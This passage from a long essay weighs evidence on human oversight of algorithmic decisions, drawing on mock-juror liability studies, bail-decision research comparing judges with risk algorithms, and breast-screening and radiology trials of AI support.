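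These results give radiologists a reason to accept alarms in particular. A radiologist who dismisses a correct alarm may be more likely to lose a lawsuit than if no AI had been used. One who accepts a false alarm orders an extra scan, and patients seldom sue over those. Ordering the scan is also legally safer when the AI result is normal and the radiologist disagrees. Legal pressure should therefore lead to more needless tests, as Bernstein told Bettelheim he feared. It should not make radiologists miss more cancers, so it can't explain why they missed more when the AI result was normal.

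However, jurors do not always prefer doctors who follow AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient after an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German doctors. Participants rated how reasonable the fictional doctor's decision about a chemotherapy dose was, from 1 to 7. All three groups rated accepting advice to give the standard dose as more reasonable than rejecting it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, they rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly.

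The American ratings look different if one compares doctors who gave the same dose:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended the same dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support added about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave. Following unusual advice and rejecting it look equally reasonable only because the benefit of having the AI's support roughly equals the benefit of following custom. Custom therefore offers some protection to a doctor who challenges a machine, but a well-judged exception that neither custom nor the AI supports is the riskiest choice.

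All of this comes from imaginary cases, whereas real juries hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence. There are few legal precedents so far, but cases may be coming. Sánchez cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor.

Reading a scan twice is one way to reduce the pressure. In a follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, 75% found a radiologist at fault after a single reading, but only 53% did after two, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Many radiologists, however, lack the time for a second reading. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. This would be fairer to doctors who had no means of spotting a fault. But if the shield covered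 only doctors who followed the AI, it would give them another reason not to challenge it. A law meant to encourage checking would also need to protect doctors who rejected the AI's advice for a reasonable, recorded reason and turned out to be wrong.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad tools

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks the usual rules on human oversight do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The promise of a human check still makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, the front-line official takes the blame, although the agency chose the tool and a company built it. On this view, a rule like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act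 could make a bad system more acceptable without making it safer.

Toro-Tobon similarly complains that putting a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Poland's job centres fit Green's argument well. Staff could in principle change a profile, which made the system look less automatic than it was, while people in profile III had little chance of getting help.

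Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve it. He does not think letting the algorithm decide without a human reviewer would solve the problem.

The best reply is that his evidence mostly counts against one form of oversight, in which a busy person reviews one output at a time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, but argue that oversight can work if organisations divide it among several people. A radiologist can correct one patient's report while somebody else looks for patterns across thousands of reports and a compliance officer can order retraining. This could catch the discrimination that the recruiters missed, and it might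 have exposed the faults in Horizon, where similar complaints were coming from branches all over the country.

The success of Allegheny's screeners is also evidence that individual review can work, but it doesn't justify a policy that requires a reviewer without considering what that person can see or do. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is close to the evidence that Green demands. The remaining disagreement is largely about what agencies should do before they have that evidence. Green would make them wait, while many existing rules let them start with a reviewer in place.

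An agency could get some of the evidence fairly cheaply by planting errors in routine work. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. A hospital could pair old scans whose diagnoses are known with deliberately wrong AI results, add them to a radiologist's list, and remove them before they reached a patient's file. If radiologists caught 30 of 100 planted errors, the hospital could directly estimate *h*, the share of wrong results that they correct, which it couldn't do from a departure rate alone.

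## When judges and algorithms disagree about bail

Bail has produced the best evidence on who is right when a judge and an algorithm disagree. In many American courts, the main question at a bail hearing is how likely the defendant is to miss his court date or commit a crime before trial. The judge does not decide guilt or punishment. Court records later show what released defendants did. They cannot show what detained defendants would have done, so a court could not test its judges by planting errors in old bail cases.

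In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang contrast bail decisions with sentencing, where judges also have to balance retribution against mercy, which is hard to measure. They add that most bail judges have no training for the job. Mistakes are expensive because detention costs a defendant about $30,000 in lost earnings and government benefits.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

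Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 commit misconduct, which here means missing court or getting arrested again before trial. An algorithm would also release 80, but it would detain ten people she released and release ten she detained. Four of the ten it would detain did commit misconduct, so it would have prevented those four cases. Nobody knows what the ten people in jail would have done, and the comparison depends on them:

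| Of the ten, number who would have committed misconduct | Total under the algorithm | Share of the 80 released |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10% |
| 4 | 12 | 15% (same as the judge) |
| 10 | 18 | 22.5% |

This is the problem of selective labels, and it means we cannot tell whether the judge or the algorithm did better here. We could fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that the ten would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, but this could be wrong if the judge detained them for a reason the records omit, such as a threat to a witness. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in such outcomes relies on assumptions that nobody can verify.

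Where chance largely decides which judge hears a case, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Researchers can then better estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved by looking at the people whom lenient judges released.

### Simulated gains in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City defendants' records to predict who would miss court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. They then simulated jailing the riskiest defendants first. This policy could have reduced "crime", which in this study mainly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

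The simulation had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. As a check, the researchers started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, since they knew how those cases turned out. The algorithm then chose which of these defendants to detain until its overall detention rate matched that of stricter judges. Its choices would have prevented more misconduct than the stricter judges' extra detentions did.

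In a later study of New York judges, *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a test for whether judges make systematic errors in predicting risk from the information they have. He reached the more cautious estimate that at least 20% of them do, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That is a minimum, so some of the other 80% may make such errors too.

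Kleinberg and colleagues compared their algorithm with judges who had not seen its predictions. Their results therefore can't show whether a judge who sees a recommendation and can reject it does better than the algorithm alone.

### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest.

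The report also contained information that the algorithm ignored, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant had a telephone, and any warnings from a court officer. Judges generally decided from the report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. They rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

The method works as follows:

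1. Confirm that judges see similar defendants. They worked rotating shifts, and within the same kind of shift their cases did not differ noticeably.
2. Take every defendant with a risk score at or below some cut-off. For each judge, plot the share of this group that she released against the share of those released who committed misconduct. Draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%, which estimates how much misconduct there would have been if the whole group had gone free.
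3. Repeat this for many cut-offs. Each cut-off corresponds to a release rate, so the results form a curve of the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from about 70% to 100%.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate.

The last step separates skill from leniency. A lenient judge may see more misconduct than a strict one because she accepts more risk. If she differs from the algorithm only in leniency, she will still release people in its order of risk, and her misconduct rate will fall on the curve. Her rate will be above the curve only if the people she releases are riskier than the same number chosen by the algorithm.

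On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, while 69% did worse than releasing people at random would have. The 2.4-point and 69% figures come from the 2023 working paper. The published article's abstract repeats the 90% and 10% figures and describes most judges' departures from the algorithm's recommendations as no better than random.

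It may seem odd that a judge who has read the file could do worse than chance. The working paper's averages, converted here to a group of 1,000 defendants, show how it could happen:

| Who decides | Released | Misconduct rate among those released | People who commit misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 830 | 15.9% | 132 |
| Algorithm | 845 | 13.8% | 117 |
| Nobody (all go free) | 1,000 | 14.7% | 147 |

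The first row shows what happened, and the other two are estimates. Releasing the 170 people whom judges detained would have added only about 15 cases of misconduct, a rate of 9%. If that estimate is right, the people judges detained were less dangerous on average than the people they released.

However, the comparison with chance is fairly uncertain. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the true figure could be 16.7%, in which case the judges did slightly better than chance on average. The share of judges who did worse than chance could also plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

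The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer. If Angelova and colleagues had not used the random assignment of judges, the share who did worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, because some outcomes are missing. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and allowed for the best and worst possible outcomes beyond it, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The city's algorithm was a simple points score, and a more sophisticated one would have beaten 95% of judges.

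### What the better judges did

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar records. The two groups seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were also more willing to release people whose reports contained an officer's warning, which was a better predictor.

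Weaker judges also released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone was accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' rate down by about 12 points at its lowest. Across all judges, most of the extra detentions were of people the algorithm recommended releasing, and misconduct did not detectably fall.

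In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug problems and what a defendant could afford. Consistent with this, they set cash bail about 10 percentage points less often and were more likely to order supervision or conditions about drugs and alcohol.

These orders make it harder to conclude that the better judges were better at predicting. A judge who correctly expects a defendant to miss a court date may prevent it by sending the defendant to drug treatment. Some of her advantage would then come from changing what defendants do, and this algorithm never recommended treatment.

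### Little chance to learn

Judges with more years of experience did no better than newer ones. This is less surprising given how little judges learn about the results of their own decisions, even the lenient ones. In this city, when police arrested a released defendant for a new, serious violent crime, the case usually went to a different judge from the one who had released him. Judges therefore heard about their colleagues' lenient mistakes more often than their own.

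Experiments suggest that feedback affects how well people predict reoffending compared with algorithms. In one study, 400 online participants guessed whether real defendants would reoffend, and learned after each guess whether it was correct. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for the COMPAS risk score. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) followed up this study and found that people fell further behind algorithms when they did not get feedback, a condition closer to that of a courtroom.

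People who learn little from outcomes may rely on habits. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* describes research showing that a simple decision tree using a few facts could accurately reproduce British bail decisions. If judges already follow such a rule, replacing it with a tested one would remove less individual judgement than it appears to.

Public scrutiny doesn't seem to be a good substitute for feedback. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before they stood for re-election. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. The judges may have wanted protection from criticism, which would fit Albright's suggestion that recommendations make mistakes less damaging to judges.

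### A trial in Wisconsin

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, appears to contradict all this. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation either to release the defendant or to require cash bail. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Always following it would have been less accurate than the judge's own decisions, mainly because it would have imposed needless cash bail more often. Llama 3, a 2024 language model much weaker than current ones, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge.

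The Wisconsin algorithm was harsher than the judge because its cut-off was stricter. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see its recommendation, the algorithm recommended cash bail 344 times and the judge imposed it 238 times. A stricter system will usually produce more false positives, even if it ranks defendants by risk more accurately. The Wisconsin trial compared the recommendations as the county issued them, whereas the mid-Atlantic study adjusted the algorithm to match each judge's release rate. An algorithm can therefore rank defendants better than a judge and still make worse decisions if officials set its cut-off badly.

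Counting both kinds of error equally also favours leniency. Only about 5% of the Wisconsin defendants were later arrested for a violent crime, so a policy of never requiring bail would have been wrong about violence in roughly 5% of cases. The judge required bail in 25% of cases, and so was probably wrong in at least 20% of all cases.

In a 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore tried many ratios for how bad needless bail is compared with wrongly releasing someone. For violent crime, the judge did better than the algorithm whenever the ratio was at least 0.35. At lower ratios the data didn't show which was better, and the algorithm wasn't clearly better at any ratio they tried. A county that forced its judge to follow these recommendations would have had no good evidence that it was improving decisions.

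### Arrests and other aims

Most of the misconduct in the mid-Atlantic city consisted of new arrests, so Wang and colleagues' objection to arrest data applies here too. A judge who knows that police stop young men in one neighbourhood far more often than elsewhere might reasonably give less weight to those men's arrest records. The judge would then look unskilled if police arrested the men again for something officers would have overlooked in another area.

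But Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend much less on where police patrol, and when they counted only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Flaws in arrest data therefore probably don't explain the main result, though they could still make the algorithm unfair to particular defendants.

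Judges may also have aims besides preventing misconduct. Suppose a judge releases a mother because her children would otherwise go into care, and detains a slightly less risky man without children. The misconduct rate among defendants the judge releases will rise, even if the judge predicted both risks perfectly. The city's law told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so this decision would be a legal error, but many people would think it was right.

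Angelova and colleagues tested whether such preferences explained the results by comparing judges with the algorithm separately by defendants' race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Favouring one of these groups therefore probably doesn't explain much of the result, but the test would not detect a judge's sympathy for a particular family.

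Where the law lets judges weigh the harm that detention causes, the same departures from the risk score might be proper. A legislature should decide whether preventing misconduct is the only aim of bail decisions before it gives a risk score any power over judges.

### Binding all judges, some of them or none

The mid-Atlantic results are a serious argument for making every judge follow the algorithm. In the table above, following its recommendations releases slightly more people and still leads to 15 fewer cases of misconduct per 1,000 defendants. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating the decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year.

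One drawback is that the city would lose what its better judges add. Misconduct in their cases was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's rate, compared with 3.5 points above it for the weaker judges. Judges could still order treatment for people who were released, but if the algorithm recommended detention, a better judge could no longer free someone she thought treatment would keep out of trouble.

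Binding every judge to the algorithm would also make it harder to find out whether the algorithm was still accurate. Researchers could estimate its performance only because some judges released people whom others would have detained. If the court detained everyone above the cut-off, it would never learn how they would have behaved if released. The algorithm could become too harsh on a group of defendants without anyone noticing. The court would have to keep releasing some people above the cut-off, perhaps chosen at random, to check.

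There is some basis for a compromise that binds only the weaker judges. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. But the judges in the study decided about 600 cases each on average and released about 500 defendants. With that caseload, chance alone could move a judge's misconduct rate up or down by three percentage points, more than the average gap between judges and the algorithm.

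Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are generally too imprecise to evaluate individual judges. Among the judges' characteristics, only a past career in law enforcement was significantly linked to worse performance. It would be crude to require every judge with that background to follow the algorithm.

Limiting the kinds of departure makes more sense than picking out judges. A court could require a specific, checkable reason for each departure and reject reasons that have not predicted misconduct, such as an out-of-state address. It could also, as Angelova and colleagues suggest, give the algorithm the information that the better judges use, or send judges regular reports on the people they released. Rambachan's results also support replacing judges' decisions only in the kinds of case where judges make systematic mistakes.

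For this city, the evidence is stronger for letting the algorithm overrule judges to release people than to detain them. If everyone the algorithm recommended releasing had gone free, an estimated 13.8% would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among the people judges did release. A modest way to start would be to require a second judge to review each detention that went against a recommendation to release, about one case in ten. The second judge might be less affected by a violent case that the first had just heard.

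The evidence from Wisconsin offers no such support. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for cases in which following the algorithm would reduce errors even on the least favourable assumptions about the missing outcomes. They found such cases only among defendants with high scores and a warning of violence, and the improvement was about 0.4 percentage points. A court would therefore need to study its own judges before deciding which of their decisions an algorithm may reverse.

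### Parole, sentencing and custody

Parole is the closest comparison to bail, because parole boards also want to know whether someone will reoffend. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* reports that a forecasting tool influenced parole decisions in Pennsylvania and reduced both violent and non-violent crime. It also describes a biased tool in New York State that led to wrongful parole denials.

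Sentencing decisions are much harder to evaluate than bail decisions. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores before passing sentence. The judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. This would be a mistake if reoffending were all that mattered. But many people think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and data on later arrests can't show that they are wrong.

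When a court decides where a child will live in a custody dispute, nobody sees how the child would have done in the other home. Even if researchers could compare similar children, they would still have to agree on how to weigh schooling against happiness, or safety against contact with both parents.

Algorithms for custody cases often use the facts of past cases to predict how courts will rule. *A model for predicting court decisions on child custody* is an example of this work. Even a model that predicted every ruling correctly would reproduce the courts' mistakes. The same applies to alerts in some Chinese courts, which warn judges when a draft ruling departs from earlier ones. If such a system disagrees with a judge about custody, the disagreement shows at most that earlier judges usually ruled differently on similar facts.

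## When doctors and AI systems disagree about a diagnosis

Doctors can settle some disagreements that a court has to leave open. If a radiologist reads a breast X-ray as normal but an AI system flags it as suspicious, the clinic can recall the woman for more tests and, if necessary, a biopsy. If it doesn't recall her, doctors may still find a cancer at her next screening, or before then as an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between screenings after a normal result. This feedback is slow and far from complete. A biopsy can show that a woman has cancer, but not whether the cancer would ever have harmed her. Some tumours grow so slowly that finding them only leads to needless treatment, a problem known as overdiagnosis.

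### Two large breast-screening studies

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results for 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, AI software first scored the images for risk and marked suspicious areas for radiologists to check. Two radiologists read the high-risk examinations and one read the rest, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

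PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was larger but not randomised. Its 119 radiologists chose when to use the software, and for 260,739 of the 461,818 women, at least one radiologist used it.

| Per 1,000 women | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 22 | 20 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
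| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | not yet reported | not yet reported |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives MASAI's detection rates. The trial's recall rates come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which Sánchez summarises.

Both studies found more cancers with AI, and neither found a large rise in recalls. The benefit of the extra detections is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group and 93 in the control group. That is 12% fewer, but the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed that AI did not make interval cancers much more common, which was its aim.

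Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The difference was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more tumours, even harmless ones. It is calculated here as detected cancers divided by detected plus interval cancers. At MASAI's rates, the extra detections alone would have raised it to about 78% even if no interval cancers had been prevented.

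Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is reassuring, though small invasive tumours that would have stayed harmless can have much the same features.

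Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry in PRAIM. More than half of its extra detections were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and sometimes never do. Detection of these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could have been due to chance. Some radiologists also biased the comparison by opening the software mainly for examinations it had tagged as normal, then switching to another program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but a randomised trial would not have needed the correction.

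The AI system did not overrule anyone in either study. In MASAI, the software decided only whether a second radiologist would read a mammogram, and using it cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial therefore supports letting software decide where people direct their attention, but it did not test letting software overrule the one remaining radiologist.

### The German safety net

PRAIM is more informative about disagreement because its software recorded what happened when its rating conflicted with a radiologist's. The software rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious, which led to the 2,233 alerts described earlier. Radiologists accepted just under half of the alerts and found 204 cancers as a result.

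The 204 cancers found after an alert were about one in eight of all the cancers found in the AI group. Radiologists seem to have taken the alerts seriously, since they spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with an alert, more than three times as long as on those with neither an alert nor a tag. Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly overstated, because two radiologists read each woman's images and the other one might have caught some. Sixty-one of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, a higher share than among all the group's cancers.

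More often, the software tagged an examination as normal but radiologists sent it to a consensus conference, where several of them discuss a case. This happened with 8,032 examinations.

| Disagreement | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist saw nothing, software highly suspicious, radiologist then agreed | 541 | 204 | 38% |
| Software tagged as normal, radiologists suspicious | 1,905 | 20 | 1% |

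The comparison makes the software look better than it is, because the first row leaves out every alert that radiologists rejected. Still, the second row shows that when radiologists recalled a woman whom the software had classified as normal, they were wrong about 99 times in 100.

If the "normal" tag had been final, those 1,905 women would have avoided a recall, but 20 of them would have had a cancer missed. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls 15% lower. This estimate is more trustworthy than most simulations of giving AI the final decision, because radiologists had read the images and followed up whatever they found suspicious.

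Nobody yet knows whether radiologists were right to reject the 1,156 alerts they dismissed. The women concerned went home, and Eisemann and colleagues planned to look for later cancers over two to three years. Until those results appear, the study can't show whether radiologists should have been free to dismiss the alert. If very few of the women develop cancer, the dismissals will have spared hundreds of them needless tests, but if many do, there will be a case for recalling every woman who triggers an alert.

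### When British readers overruled the software

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) has the follow-up data that PRAIM still lacks. It used old X-rays from two London screening centres, whose records showed what had happened to each woman over the next 39 months. Google's software replaced the second of the two usual readers, and pairs of specialists then settled the disputed cases, as they would in a clinic. At one centre, the specialists also reviewed cases that both readers had flagged for recall.

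In 2,400 cases, the specialists overruled the software's recommendation to recall a woman. They were right in 2,307 of them (96%), because the women stayed free of cancer. In the other 93 they missed a cancer, about one for every 25 healthy women they spared a recall.

Ordinary screening had also missed most of the 93 cancers. Twenty-eight appeared between screenings and 52 at the next round. AI could do the most good in these cases, but the specialists' veto removed nearly all of its advantage. Before the specialists stepped in, the software or the first reader had flagged 32% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, twice as many as two human readers had. Afterwards, the figures were 9% with AI and 6% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

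The software was often right for the wrong reason, so these cases do not by themselves show that the specialists should have deferred to it. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the cancer's position was known, the software had marked the wrong place. A specialist who saw nothing in the marked area had judged it correctly, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere. A recall might have found the tumour, but only by luck or a thorough search. In another 20 cases, the software had marked the cancer but also areas that had none.

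The specialists could also consult earlier X-rays, which the software did not use. These were available for three-quarters of the 93 women, compared with half of all the women in the AI group whose cases went to the specialists. Warren and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have dismissed some warnings because the breast had not changed since the last screening. That would be a good reason for most women, but it may have misled the specialists in these cases.

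Google's breast-screening software does well without a specialist correcting it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, on 115,973 British mammograms, the software caught 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared later, while the first human reader caught 43.7%. The software cleared slightly fewer healthy women, 94.3% against 95.2%. But when the researchers tried it at 12 working sites, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset its threshold for recall. A hospital that had let the software make final decisions because of the earlier results would have had to notice the difference quickly.

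A compromise between letting the same radiologist dismiss an alert and making the software's decision final is to let the AI send the case to new reviewers. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a Hungarian programme that used AI in this way, as an extra reader after the usual two. The AI could not recall anyone itself. The programme found between 0.7 and 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. The British results suggest that, under such a design, the new reviewers may dismiss many of the extra cancers the AI detects.

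### Where follow-up is weaker

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the clots the software reported. The share they rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

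The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right. They may also have begun to check less carefully, or to fear being blamed for dismissing a clot the software had reported, as the mock-jury results would predict. The last two explanations are plausible because the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the period. Patients' death rate did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but deaths are a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy. People in hospital die for many other reasons, so a small change in missed clots could easily go unnoticed.

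Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless they were reading very different scans, at least one group must have made many mistakes. The hospitals could find out which by having a panel re-read a sample of disputed scans without telling its members who had made which diagnosis.

Even a panel would struggle with some illnesses. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) discusses sepsis in children. The official definition requires a suspected infection, which researchers in practice take to mean that a doctor ordered a laboratory test for one. A system trained on records labelled this way learns partly to predict what doctors will do. If it warns of sepsis but the doctor disagrees and orders no test, the record will show no sepsis, and the doctor will seem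 to have been right.

Sokol and colleagues write that doctors err in only 1% or 2% of cases in visual specialties such as radiology, compared with about 15% in many other fields. AI could therefore prevent more mistakes outside radiology, but hospitals would find it harder to tell whether it had prevented them. The good results from AI in breast screening don't justify giving a sepsis alert the same authority.

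### Why seeing the answer may not help

The obvious way to combine a doctor's knowledge with an AI's is to show the doctor the AI's prediction. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who judged chest X-rays from 324 patients. Alongside each X-ray, the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Since most chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers used the averaged opinion of five specialists as the correct answer.

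The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their estimates towards them, but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate, which shows that they had useful information the AI lacked. An ideal reasoner who combined both sources would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

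The average hid two opposite effects. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when it was unsure. A perfectly rational person would never expect to do worse with more information, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake. They fitted this equation, in which odds are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that he does not:

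log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and her own (*d*), and would count only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The best fit for the real radiologists was *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they gave the AI much less weight than their own view. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just examined.

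Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 20%, and the AI estimates 40%. Using the fitted weights, she would raise her estimate to about 32%. But if the AI's estimate is higher because of a faint shadow that she has already taken into account, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 20%. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates when the AI gave a middling probability, and their accuracy fell in those cases.

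By itself, giving the AI too little weight would only have reduced how much the doctors gained from it. The harm came from counting the same evidence twice, so a campaign to make doctors trust AI more could backfire if they kept double-counting.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case. For one common finding, the best policy was to leave about half the cases to the AI alone, even if a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful. Radiologists would decide most of the others without seeing the AI's prediction. This resembles the online fact-checking experiment, in which nearly all the gain came from dividing the work. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for a clear separation of roles.

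This result calls for caution, partly because "accurate" here means close to the judgement of five experts, who could all make the same mistake. The AI also dates from 2019, and a stronger one would give uncertain predictions less often. And 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI, so a hospital that could identify them in advance might show them its predictions. But experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would improve.

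The main argument for keeping a radiologist involved is that she knows things the AI does not, but seeing the AI's advice may make her use that knowledge less well. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, which reports another chest X-ray experiment, found that clinical history helped radiologists most in the cases where it should matter most, as long as they did not see an AI prediction. When they saw both, they moved further from the best answer in those same cases. Agarwal and colleagues found no such conflict on average, but an average could hide one.

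*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI generally did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. This shortfall occurred mainly in decision tasks and where the AI alone was better than the person. Where the person was better, adding AI tended to help.

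MASAI and PRAIM don't contradict this, because they compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and neither study had a group in which the AI decided alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison also picks the better performer, human or AI, in hindsight. A hospital can't do that until it has measured both on its own patients.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same research, offers a more hopeful explanation. In most of the experiments, participants never found out whether their decisions had been correct, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Results were somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback. Explanations of the AI's reasoning were associated with better results when participants also got feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. These comparisons are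 between different studies, so other differences between the studies may account for the results. But they suggest that radiologists could make better use of a veto if they learned what happened to the patients whose diagnoses were disputed.

### Language models

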